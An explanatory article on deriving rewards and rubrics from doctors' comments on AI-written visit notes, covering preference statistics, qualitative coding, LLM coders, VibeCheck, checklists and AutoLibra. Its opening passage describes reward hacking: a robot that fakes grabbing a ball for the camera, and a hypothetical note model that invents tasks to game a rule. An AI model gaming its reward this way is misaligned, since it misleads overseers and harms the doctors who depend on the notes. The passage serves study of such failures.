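Part of the problem is statistical. If a reward model's score for a draft is the draft's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, then a draft that scores two points above the mean will on average be only one point better than the mean, because high scores tend to include positive errors. Picking the top-scoring draft still helps, but the expected gain in quality is half the gain in score.

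Training can make this worse, because the model keeps changing what it writes and may arrive at outputs whose score has little to do with their quality. Shen and colleagues describe a simulated robot that researchers trained to grab a ball by rewarding it for positive feedback from people. It learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to have grabbed the ball. The note model could similarly learn to open every note with a task, writing "Review results tomorrow" even when there was no task. Doctors would soon skip the first line and miss the telephone call they really needed to make.

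Automatic checks don't remove the risk. The survey of complex feedback warns that training a model with a reward unrelated to whether its answers are correct can still raise its score on an automatic check. The developers could keep some new comments out of training and read them to see whether the notes have improved, since doctors can complain about new faults that a fixed rule about the first two lines can't detect.

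### Sixty doctors out of a hundred

To learn how many doctors share the complaint, a team might ask a hundred of them to choose between a short note, where the call is easy to find, and a long one. Suppose sixty choose the short note. The Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the share of choices into a difference between scores, gives the short note a score that is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. At least three quite different clinics would produce the same difference.

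| | Divided clinic | Shared leaning | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the doctors want | 60 always choose the short note, 40 always the long one | Each of the 100 chooses the short note 60% of the time | 20 always choose the short note, 80 can't choose and pick at random |
| Expected share for the short note | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Score difference | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a doctor answers differently when asked again | 0% | 48% | 40% |
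| Share who would tick "can't choose" | 0% | 0% | 80% |

In the divided clinic, a model trained to write short notes would write the wrong kind of note for the same 40 doctors every day, so the developers should probably offer two versions. Where the doctors share a leaning, the short note is a reasonable default for everyone. In the third clinic, the short note suits 20 doctors, and the developers should ask the other 80 why they couldn't choose.

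Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove more generally that when labels are anonymous and people must pick one of two outputs, the data show which way the group leans, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many people had no strict preference. More labels of the same kind don't help. Asking the same person twice shows how much disagreement is lasting, and a "can't choose" button shows how many people have no strict preference, so a team needs both to tell all such cases apart. In the divided clinic, for instance, two doctors picked at random disagree 48% of the time but no doctor ever contradicts herself, so all the disagreement is between people.

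This is a workshop paper, and its experiments use only artificial data built to match the theory. The proof also assumes that only a person's stable preferences link her first and second answers. A real doctor may remember her first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make her indecision look like disagreement between doctors.

Comments could show the division more directly. If 40 doctors write that they can't take over a patient from the short note, they clearly aren't choosing at random. But a doctor who did choose at random may still give a reason if the form requires one. Comments are therefore useful for discovering a possible division, which is better confirmed by repeating the questions.

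A preference label also records very little about how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when people differ in ways the data don't record, standard preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average chance that a judge prefers an output to an alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when three equally large groups judge summaries.

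| Reward for each summary | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it comes first because it wins just over 50% of comparisons with either of the others. This can happen because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who rates one summary 1 point above another picks it 73% of the time, and a person who rates it 3 points higher picks it 95% of the time. A preference three times as strong adds only 22 percentage points. If Group A wrote that the medium summary is useless to them and Group C wrote that they hardly care, a reader would know which comment to take more seriously.

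### What the written reasons in HelpSteer3 add

According to the survey of complex feedback, HelpSteer3's binary labels hold most of the information about the majority preference, while scores and written reasons add only a little. The survey is an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Each of HelpSteer3's 40,476 samples contains two responses to the same request. Several annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified the score in one or two sentences. In another part of the collection, annotators commented on each response at greater length.

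The analysis relies on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

mutual information = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

Information is measured in bits. If the majority is equally likely to prefer either response, the uncertainty about its choice is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Suppose one annotator's label matches the majority 90% of the time. After seeing the label, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so the label carries about 0.53 bits of information about the majority's choice.

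To estimate these quantities, the survey team trained a simple classifier to predict the majority preference from an annotator's binary label, and measured how uncertain its predictions were on judgements held out from training. They then added the annotator's score as an input, and finally the written reason, which a small language model had converted into a list of 384 numbers. The drop in uncertainty at each step estimates how much information the new input added.

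This test favours labels almost by construction, because each annotator's label is one of the votes that determine the majority preference. If three annotators chose by tossing coins, each label would still match the majority 75% of the time and carry 0.19 bits of information about it. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three scores for each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped pairs where even these differed widely. The reasons were added last, so their measured contribution included only information that the label and score had not already supplied. If the target had been which sentence of a response to move, the label would have carried almost no information about it.

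The method puts written feedback at a further disadvantage. The classifier receives a yes-or-no label intact, but a small language model first converts a sentence into 384 numbers, which may leave out much of its meaning. The survey argues that using the same method throughout keeps the comparison fair, but that would be true only if the method handled both kinds of input equally well.

The survey's more favourable findings about words have problems too. When the classifier already had the annotator's preferred response as input, the written reasons supplied another 0.89 bits about how strongly the annotator preferred it. Strength has three levels, so the maximum was log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. When the team shuffled the reasons among annotators, the figure fell to about zero. However, the annotation rules required each reason to begin by stating that one response was "slightly better", "better"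 or "much better" than the other. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*, the dataset's web page, gives an example in which a score of −1 comes with the words "slightly better" and a score of −3 with "much better". The survey describes no step that removes these openings, so the classifier may have relied largely on restatements of the score.

The survey also concludes that comments point towards improvements, but its test shows only that a comment tends to resemble the response it is about, as one would expect when a program and a comment on it mention the same software module. For each pair of responses, the team subtracted the rejected response's list of numbers from the preferred one's, did the same with the comments on them, and measured how similar the directions of the two differences were. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity was 0.07, against zero for shuffled pairs. The team considers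 this meaningful because unrelated lists of this length usually score very close to zero. Subtracting in this order is supposed to make each difference a direction of improvement. But reversing a preference reverses both differences and leaves their similarity unchanged, so the 0.07 can't depend on which response people preferred.

A third claim is that words help to explain why annotators disagree. The team tested this with the text of the responses and deliberately left out the comments, because a written reason would reveal how its author had voted. The responses explained about 10% of the variation in disagreement. This suggests that some kinds of response divide people more than others, but it doesn't show whether comments help to explain disagreement.

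A team can't use the analysis to determine how useful a comment like the doctor's is, because HelpSteer3's annotators were judging other people's conversations under detailed rules. One rule was to avoid first-person statements, so a comment containing "the one thing I must do tomorrow" would have broken it.

### Values that may not fit on one scale

A deeper objection is that better data could never give the right score, because some values can't be put on a single scale. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. The doctor may care both about reaching patients quickly and about deciding for herself what is urgent. Note A sorts her tasks by urgency, and note B lists them in the order they came up. She considers both carefully and finds neither better.

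She might think notes A and B are equally good. Philosophers test this with the small-improvement argument. Suppose the developers correct a spelling mistake in note A. She prefers the corrected version to the original, but still can't choose between it and note B. If A and B had been equally good, she should now prefer the corrected A to B.

No scalar reward fits these judgements. She has no preference between A and B, or between corrected A and B, so all three would need the same score, yet she prefers corrected A to A. Scalar rewards also can't represent circular preferences, which according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) happen when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, she might prefer one note to a second for its order, the second to a third for its completeness, and the third to the first for its brevity.

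Forced choices hide all this. When HelpSteer3's annotators considered two responses tied, they had to mark a slight preference for the shorter one, so some of the apparent preference for brevity in the data comes from the instructions. A "can't choose" button would help, but Saravanan and colleagues group ties, refusals and incomparable options together, so even their method would not distinguish a doctor who finds two notes equally good from one who can't compare them.

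The usual reply is that developers cannot avoid making the trade-off. The model has to write some note, and that note either sorts the tasks or doesn't. If the reward leaves out the doctor's wish to decide for herself, that wish gets a weight of zero. Shirali and colleagues similarly argue that a single model serving users with different preferences has to combine those preferences somehow, and that weighting some users more than others needs a strong justification.

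The reply is correct, but it shows only that somebody has to choose, not that the values share a common scale or that the score a reward model learns from anonymous labels is the right way to choose between them. A hospital can decide that better ordering never makes up for leaving an allergy out of a note, without working out how many well-ordered notes an allergy is worth. It can also let each doctor pick a layout, although it will still have to choose a default.

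## Sorting comments into categories and counting them

A hospital that puts a comment box under every visit note will soon have more comments than anyone can keep track of, and the people who read them will mostly remember the angry ones. Researchers deal with this by coding, which in qualitative research means assigning passages of text to named categories, or codes. The team can then count how many doctors complain that something in a note is hard to find, but coding reduces each comment to a label or two.

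### From comments to a count

Suppose the team has 1,000 comments. It first reads about a hundred without sorting them, to learn what doctors write about, and then drafts categories. In inductive coding the categories come from the comments, while in deductive coding they come from a list the team already had, such as the hospital's standards for a good note. A team that used only such a list could easily have a category for missing information but none for information that is present but hard to find.

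The team then writes a codebook, which explains when to use each category. An entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Key point buried |
| Definition | The reader had trouble finding something that is in the note |
| Apply to | Comments about searching, scrolling back or a task that comes too late |
| Do not apply to | Comments about missing information, or about length alone |
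| Example | "It has everything, but the one thing I must do tomorrow is buried." |

The exclusions prevent many disagreements. Without the one about length, one coder would file "Far too long" here and another wouldn't.

Two people then code the same comments without seeing each other's decisions. They discuss where they differed, revise the codebook and try again on new comments. When their disagreements no longer come from unclear definitions, they code the rest of the comments and count how many fall into each category.

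*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling comments from a one-hour focus group in which four medical students discussed an AI tool for practising clinical cases. Three coders, also medical students, worked separately through 48 excerpts. Where their labels differed, they chose one, created a new label that included both ideas, or kept both. They ended up with 49 labels and applied them 122 times, an average of about two and a half times each. A set of labels this detailed preserves a lot of what the students said, but most of its counts are too small to compare.

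Merging categories raises the count in each one but makes it less specific. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of computer security staff, two coders had separate codes for writing scripts with a language model and for writing rules that detect attacks. The coders later combined both under security engineering. That is sensible for describing what the staff do, but a developer who wanted to improve only the script writing would need the original codes.

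### Codebooks and reflexive thematic analysis

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* used a codebook and two independent coders but deliberately did not calculate how often the coders agreed. It followed the psychologists Braun and Clarke, who regard coding as interpretation by a particular researcher. In their reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher constructs themes from the material, such as "doctors use the note as a to-do list". Another researcher might construct a different theme from the same comments without either being wrong. In a codebook approach, by contrast, a coder who files a comment about a missing allergy under "key point buried" has made a mistake.

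One researcher did all the interviewing, coding and writing for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, and condensed 210 coded passages into six themes. There was no second coder to compare with, so the researcher kept memos during coding and asked participants to check the results. Two researchers coded all the material for *Label from Somewhere* (2026), but they compared their readings to expose blind spots and did not compute an agreement score.

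Reflexive analysis fits the interpretive position, and it works well for a team that wants to understand what doctors use a note for. A team that wants to report that a quarter of comments concern buried information needs a codebook and a check that coders agree, because the figure means little if another coder would have found a tenth. It would be a mistake to publish the percentage of comments under each theme of a reflexive analysis as if it were a measurement.

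### Cohen's kappa

The simplest check is the share of comments on which two coders made the same decision. This is too generous, because two people who labelled comments at random would also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose coders A and B each decide whether "key point buried" applies to 100 comments.

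| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A: no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A and B agree on 85 of the 100 comments (both answer yes to 20 and no to 65), so observed agreement is 0.85. A answers yes to 25% of the comments and B to 30%. If they picked comments at random at these rates, they would both answer yes to 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of the comments and both answer no to 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, meaning that A and B achieved 62.5% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A common scale by Landis and Koch, which DeRegnaucourt and colleagues also use, labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though the boundaries are only conventions.

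Kappa falls when a category is rare. If A and B had the same 15 disagreements but agreed on only 3 yeses and on 82 noes, observed agreement would still be 0.85. Chance agreement would rise to 0.81, and kappa would drop to 0.21.

A high kappa does not show that a category is good. If A and B followed a codebook that put every complaint about length under "key point buried", they could agree almost perfectly, but the team might shorten notes that doctors only wanted reordered. Kappa also can't show who is right about the 15 disputed comments.

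A high kappa doesn't mean much if the coders saw each other's work. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026), one researcher coded a focus group transcript and another reviewed the finished result to produce a reference coding. Their kappa was 0.93. Two analysts who coded the same transcript with the same ten codes, but without seeing the reference, matched it with an average kappa of 0.34. The rarity of the codes, which each applied to about 8% of the passages on average, doesn't explain the difference, because they were equally rare for the pair who reached 0.93.

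### Language models as coders

Coding is slow, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a review from August 2026, describes a team that used a Llama 3 model to process 38 interviews in 8 days, compared with 4 months for the human-led analysis. The model was right in 84% of its yes-or-no coding decisions. The team's own report, *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, reports only some evidence of greater efficiency and recommends that researchers review everything the model codes.

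Hill and colleagues gave their ten codes to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts that makes ChatGPT follow a coding procedure. The models matched the reference on 93.5% of decisions, against 92.7% for the two analysts, and both groups had an average kappa of 0.34. Neither group did well. The models found only 30% of the places where the reference applied a code, and the analysts found 34%. When the models had to develop their own categories and support them with quotations, about 12% of the passages they cited had some fault, often because a model had coded the words of the researchers running the session. About 1% gave no support at all. The models also tended to miss meaning that participants only implied, for example about the support people get from one another.

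DeRegnaucourt and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the medical students' 49 codes to the 48 excerpts, which required 2,352 decisions. It agreed with the students on 96% of them, and the average kappa was 0.71. A coder who never applied a code would have agreed on 95%, so the 96% is not impressive. If we treat the students' decisions as correct, GPT-4o had a recall of 77% and a precision of 62%. It applied codes 151 times where the students had applied them 122 times, so a team relying on its counts would have overstated the total by about a quarter.

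GPT-4o made some surprisingly basic errors, such as failing to apply the code "history taking" to an excerpt in which a student mentioned practising "that history-taking". It also treated features that students merely suggested as things they had experienced, read too much excitement or confusion into their tone, and lost track of an idea that continued from one excerpt to the next. It did much worse at inventing categories than at applying them. The researchers judged 42% of its 137 suggestions unreasonable, and it missed 21 of the students' 49 codes. The codebook contained example quotations from the same transcript, which presumably made it easier to apply there than to new comments.

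Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on transcripts from physics education. After tuning the prompts and settings, they obtained a kappa above 0.6 for three themes and moderate agreement on another.

All these tests use human coding as the answer key, so a model is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with a person, even if the person was wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem. Three trained coders and five language models applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages that schoolteachers sent to an AI tool. A message could have several codes, so the researchers measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes both coders assigned divided by the number that either assigned. If one coder files a comment under "key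 point buried" and "too long", and another only under "key point buried", the similarity is 1/2. The average similarity was 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model.

An education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In 515 clear choices between a person's codes and a model's, the researcher preferred the person's 51.5% of the time, which is close to an even split. A team relying only on the earlier figures would probably have rejected the models. The choice of model mattered more than whether a person or a model did the coding. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%.

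The comparison also produced likely examples of coders agreeing on a poor interpretation. The people agreed fairly well, at 0.48, on when a message concerned skills in English language arts. The expert endorsed that code 61% of the time when only a model had applied it, and 30% of the time when only a person had. For other codes, the models did worse. They often labelled a request as being for a summative assessment, a test at the end of a period of teaching, when the teacher hadn't said what the test was for. The expert endorsed 21% of these labels, compared with 75% of those that only a person had applied.

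The results for individual codes are tentative. The expert chose between whole sets of codes, so a code's result could depend on the others in its set, and half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the coders. Their advice to decide code by code what to delegate is still sound. They judged that six of the 72 codes were suitable for automation and 15 needed people. For the visit notes, people should write the codebook and check a random sample of the model's decisions, including comments it left uncoded, because otherwise they would not see what it missed.

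### VibeCheck and its successors

Researchers have also automated the whole sequence from drafting categories to counting. An early example is *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), a system that looks for differences in style between two language models. It started from preference pairs without user comments, so it had to infer what might explain the choices.

In the discovery stage, GPT-4o reads a random sample of 20 requests with both responses, five at a time, and proposes "vibes". A vibe is a scale with a description of each end, such as tone (formal to friendly). The system keeps the vibes that come up most often.

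Two cheaper models then act as LLM judges. For each pair of responses, a judge gives 1 if model A is higher on the scale, −1 if model B is, and 0 if they are similar or the scale doesn't apply. Each judge scores each pair in both orders, and its score becomes 0 if the order changes its answer. The system averages the two judges' scores and rounds the result to −1, 0 or 1. It discards a vibe if the judges' kappa is below 0.2, which is a very lenient standard. It also discards vibes that barely separate the models, using a cut-off of 0.05 for the average score over all pairs. If model A is friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs, less friendly in 20 and similar in 30, the average is (50 − 20) / 100, or 0.30.

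Two simple statistical models then use the remaining scores, one to predict which language model wrote a response and the other to predict which response the user preferred. GPT-4o examines the pairs whose writer the system misidentified and proposes more vibes. This usually happens over three rounds.

Dunlap and colleagues wanted to know why users of LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, liked Llama-3-70b about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which did better on standard benchmarks. VibeCheck found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics, all of which correlated with users' preferences. The traits it found, called vibes, identified which model wrote a response with 80% accuracy and which response users preferred with 61% accuracy, compared with about 50% by chance. Ten vibes that GPT-4o listed without seeing the data were 72% and 61% accurate,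 so finding vibes in the data helped to tell the models apart but not to predict what people liked.

VibeCheck's higher figures in other tests need careful interpretation. It predicted preferences between image captions with 89% accuracy, but two language models had supplied those preferences. In a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, it found most of the differences that 200 annotators had noticed, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues add that the cheap judges are often wrong, that repeated runs can produce different vibes, and that a vibe linked to preference doesn't necessarily cause it. As Itzhak and colleagues note, VibeCheck also analyzes populations, so it can't determine what a particular doctor wants.

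Later tools apply the same idea with different methods. StringSight, described on the website of VibeCheck's first author, extracts traits from each response, groups similar ones and calculates how they relate to any scores the user supplies. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for features that explain the labels in preference data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an abstract on the same kind of method, reports that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) extends the approach to the preferences of LLM judges.

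Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a method similar to VibeCheck with one based on a sparse autoencoder. The two were about equally accurate, but the VibeCheck-like method described behaviour in broader terms. For a preview version of a Gemini model, for example, it produced the description "uses tables", while the autoencoder method identified the table-drawing characters. A direct count confirmed that tables were more common in the preview version, appearing in 13.9% of its responses compared with 0.7% of the stable version's.

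In another test, Kempf and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. Whenever this difference appeared, it correctly identified the model, but it appeared in only 3.4% of cases. VibeCheck would have discarded it, because its average score on VibeCheck's scale would be 0.034, below the cut-off of 0.05.

### Frequent complaints and rare ones

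Counts help teams find frequent problems and track them over time. If "key point buried" applies to 25 comments in 100 and "odd abbreviation" to three, the team knows which complaint is more common among people who comment. Suppose the 25 falls to 15 in a new sample of 100 after an update. The 95% margin of error on that ten-point drop is about 11 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Coders A and B also differed by five points on the same comments, so a change of coder or language model between samples could account for half of the drop.

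A rare comment may matter more than any of the common ones. If one comment in 200 reports a missing allergy, a random sample of 100 comments has about a 61% chance of including no such report. Even if one turns up, it will be at the bottom of a table sorted by frequency. A hospital should therefore have someone read every comment that suggests harm to a patient.

Developers also can't tell from a count how to fix the problem. The coders deliberately put every meaning of "buried" in one category, so developers have to read the 25 comments.

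## Turning comments into checklists and rubrics

A hospital can count its doctors' complaints to learn what was wrong with last month's visit notes, but it can't use the count to score new notes from the model. To score those, it needs criteria that can be applied without a doctor's comments. A rubric is a list of such criteria, often weighted, and a checklist is a rubric made up of yes-or-no questions. The doctor's comment could become "Does the note open with the tasks due the next day?", which an LLM judge could answer for every note.

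In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) turned real comments on AI-written visit notes into checklists. The team came from the University of Chicago and Abridge, a company whose software writes such notes from recorded consultations.

### From 7,700 comments to 25 questions

Zhou and colleagues had star ratings and written comments from more than 21,000 visits. They focused on the assessment and plan, the section of the note where a doctor records diagnoses and the tests and treatments that should follow. About 7,700 comments concerned this section.

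They gave the comments to GPT-4o in eight batches, because the model couldn't take them all at once. The prompt asked for general yes-or-no questions that each dealt with several comments, with "yes" meaning a good note. GPT-4o drafted 97 questions.

Many of these questions overlapped. The team converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked any two whose lists had a similarity of at least 0.85, and had GPT-4o merge each linked group into a single question. Another model, o3-mini, then identified questions that didn't apply to every visit or that a judge couldn't answer without reading other sections of the note. The team dropped these, which left 50 questions.

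The team then tested whether an LLM judge could enforce each question. For each one, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite ten passing notes so that each should fail. For a question about pronouns, for instance, it could change "she" to "he". A question's enforceability is the share of rewritten notes to which the judge answers "no". The team dropped ten questions that scored below 0.7, including one about avoiding unnecessary and speculative language, and kept 40.

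Finally, a search program chose the subset with the highest score on this formula:

score = 0.5 × coverage + 0.5 × diversity − 0.0005 × number of questions

Coverage is the share of comments that at least one question addresses, as judged by a language model. Diversity is 1 minus the average overlap between the sets of comments that different questions address, so it falls when two questions address the same comments. The last term is a small penalty for length. The search selected 25 questions.

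This process would probably not have preserved our doctor's full complaint. The team allowed no "not applicable" answers, and some visits leave no task for the next day, so the second step should have removed any question about whether the note opens with tomorrow's tasks. One of the 25 questions is whether the section includes the follow-up actions discussed during the visit. Her note passes because it includes the telephone call. Another is whether the section is clearly structured for future review, so the judge would have to decide whether one buried task amounts to bad structure.

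### Comparison with a checklist written without comments

For comparison, the team asked GPT-4o to write a checklist without showing it any comments, and got ten questions.

| Measure | Without comments (10 questions) | From comments (25 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Diversity | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| Average enforceability | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy in predicting stars | 0.62 | 0.70 |
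| Average drop in score for damaged notes | 0.91 | 2.30 |
| Scores on 109 preference pairs | No significant difference | Preferred notes scored significantly higher |

The lead in coverage is one percentage point, or about 77 of 7,700 comments. A lead was to be expected, since the search had maximised coverage and diversity and the resulting list was two and a half times as long. The baseline's reported coverage of 98% is more revealing, because none of its ten questions is about the order or layout of the section. The model that judged whether comments were addressed presumably applied a loose standard, and might have matched a complaint about a buried call with the baseline's question about whether follow-up plans are specified.

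The accuracy figure comes from a predictor that never saw a note. For each comment, the team recorded which checklist questions addressed it, and a simple statistical model used that record to guess whether the doctor had given one star or five. The team left out comments with two, three or four stars, such as our doctor's. Of the rest, 1,113 had one star and 680 had five, so always guessing one star would be right 62% of the time, and the baseline did no better. The comment-based checklist reached 70%, with a margin of error of nearly five points on a test set of about 359 comments, so doctors complain about some topics on the longer list more than others. The test did not measure whether notes that pass more of the questions get more stars.

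The team also damaged 207 publicly available notes, for example by deleting, repeating or shuffling sentences, and compared their scores before and after. Scores fell by 2.30 on the longer checklist and 0.91 on the baseline. These are most likely numbers of questions, in which case the notes lost about 9% of their marks on both checklists and the longer one was no more sensitive overall. However, shuffling the sentences within a section significantly lowered scores on the longer checklist but not on the baseline. This is relevant to our doctor, whose note has the right sentences in the wrong order.

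The preference pairs are the best evidence in the study, because the judge scored actual notes that people had compared. For each pair, at least two clinical experts at the company had agreed on which version of a section was better. The preferred versions scored higher on average on the comment-based checklist. But the team tested only whether the averages differed, which doesn't show how often the checklist would pick the version a hospital's doctors prefer. A list of 25 questions also produces finer scores than a list of ten, so it detects small differences more easily. A fairer baseline would have been 25 questions written without using the comments.

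Average enforceability was the same for both lists. The test is still a good idea, because LLM judges tend to approve of what they read. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2025 paper on this tendency, had 14 models check one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most of the models accepted at least 96% of the good feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the bad. The far better result on the visit notes may be due to the rewriting, since a model told to make a note fail is likely to make the fault obvious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the rewritten notes.

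Five of the six people on the team list Abridge as an employer or affiliation, and the sixth did the work as an intern there. The comments are private and the experts worked for the company, so outsiders can't repeat the study. The team is fairly open about the study's limits and says it still has to test the checklist with practising clinicians. For now there is moderate evidence, mostly from the shuffled notes and the preference pairs, that the comments added something, but little evidence of how much.

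### AutoLibra

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) derived criteria from comments on AI agents and checked the criteria more strictly. Each comment refers to a complete record of what an agent did. GPT-4o splits the comment into separate points, links each point to the behaviour it concerns, and marks that behaviour as good or bad. It would split our doctor's comment into praise for completeness and a complaint about where the call appears.

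A second model groups similar points into metrics, and each metric has a definition with examples of good and bad behaviour. An LLM judge then rates every record on every metric as good, bad or not applicable. This method could therefore keep a metric about the position of urgent tasks, because the judge can rate it "not applicable" for visits that leave no task.

Zhu and colleagues also measure coverage, but they count a point as covered only if a metric matches it and the judge gave the same verdict as the person. A complaint about a buried call, for example, would not be covered if the judge had praised the note on the matching metric. They also calculate redundancy, the share of the judge's verdicts that correspond to nothing in the comments. The system generates 20 sets of four to 13 metrics, keeps those within one percentage point of the highest coverage, and picks the least redundant.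 It then repeats the search around the number of metrics in that set until the result stops changing.

Coverage ranged from 60% for agents in social role-play to 88% for agents that browse the web. It was less than 5% lower on comments the team had held back, so the metrics were not just restatements of the comments that produced them. Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour from the metrics cut coverage by up to 30%. A definition alone evidently leaves the judge a lot of room for interpretation, and a checklist of bare questions may have the same problem.

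People checked samples from most steps. They found that 95% of the links between comments and behaviour were fully correct, as were 92% of the judge's ratings and 90% of the matches between ratings and comments. They did not check how points were grouped into metrics, because that would have taken too long.

Only one of the collections contained comments from end users, who had worked with an agent on tasks such as planning a holiday. AutoLibra produced nine metrics from these 197 records, and the metrics fitted into five categories of failure that experts had defined by hand. For all the other agents, five of the paper's authors wrote the comments, following instructions to name specific behaviour and avoid general remarks. Real users follow no such instructions, so the results for those agents probably make the method look better than it is.

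Zhu and colleagues then used the metrics to improve agents. In a puzzle game in which players change the rules as they go, two of the authors rewrote an agent's instructions three times, using the metrics as a guide. Its success rate rose from 33% to 53% according to their results table, or from 25% to 55% according to their text. Some of that gain could have come from what the two learned by watching the agent play, rather than from the metrics. They also trained a web-browsing agent on the 10% of its attempts that scored highest on the metrics, and its success rate rose from 34.8% to 39.7% after three rounds. Each round needed comments on only 18 attempts. When an LLM judge chose the attempts instead, based only on whether the agent had reached its goal, training produced no significant gain.

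*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a related method that infers a rubric from comments experts write in the margins of a document, uses it to predict what the experts would say, and revises it where the predictions are wrong. Margin comments solve part of the credit assignment problem because the expert has already marked the passage each comment is about. Collections of these comments are common in teaching and at work but rarely public, so a language model wrote some of the comments used in the experiments.

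### People change their criteria as they grade

All of these methods assume that people's criteria stay the same long enough for someone to write them down. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that the criteria often change sooner than that. They built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes several automatic tests for each. A person marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that best agree with those marks. Nine people who used language models at work tried it on a task the researchers supplied, extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

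Participants needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided after seeing more outputs that only most of the entities should be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

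One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. A consistency check would have counted those marks in the participant's favour, even though they no longer reflected what the participant thought.

Shankar's study observed nine people in one sitting, working on somebody else's task, so it can't show how long criteria take to settle. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that subject experts, like lay users, adapted their criteria after seeing outputs, though a doctor who has read thousands of visit notes may know from the start what she wants. It raises the question of whether people who adapt their criteria have really changed their minds or are reacting to the particular outputs they saw. Shankar's participants could have been doing either. Changing "all" to "most" might have sensibly corrected a rule that was too strict, or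 it might have lowered the standard because the model's mistakes had come to seem normal.

Drift causes two problems for a fixed rubric. If a team writes the rubric before anyone has read many outputs, it will have gaps. If the team derives it from comments, it describes the faults of the model that doctors were using at the time, and a new version will have different faults. The second problem is worse in training, where the model's outputs change from week to week. A hospital could deal with some of this by asking doctors to revise the criteria with each new version of the model and to regrade a few old notes. If the old notes get better marks than before, the standard has probably become more lenient.

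### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric becomes a scalar reward once the developers give each criterion a weight. An LLM judge decides which criteria an output meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight:

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

Suppose the visit-note developers choose three criteria and the model writes three drafts. Draft A is the note our doctor complained about.

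| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes every diagnosis, medicine and allergy | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens with the tasks due the next day | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats nothing | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The average is 0.73, so training makes draft C more likely, draft B less likely and draft A very slightly less likely. Using the doctor's comment this way is better than using her star rating, because her complaint now lowers a draft's score by a known amount and anyone can see why.

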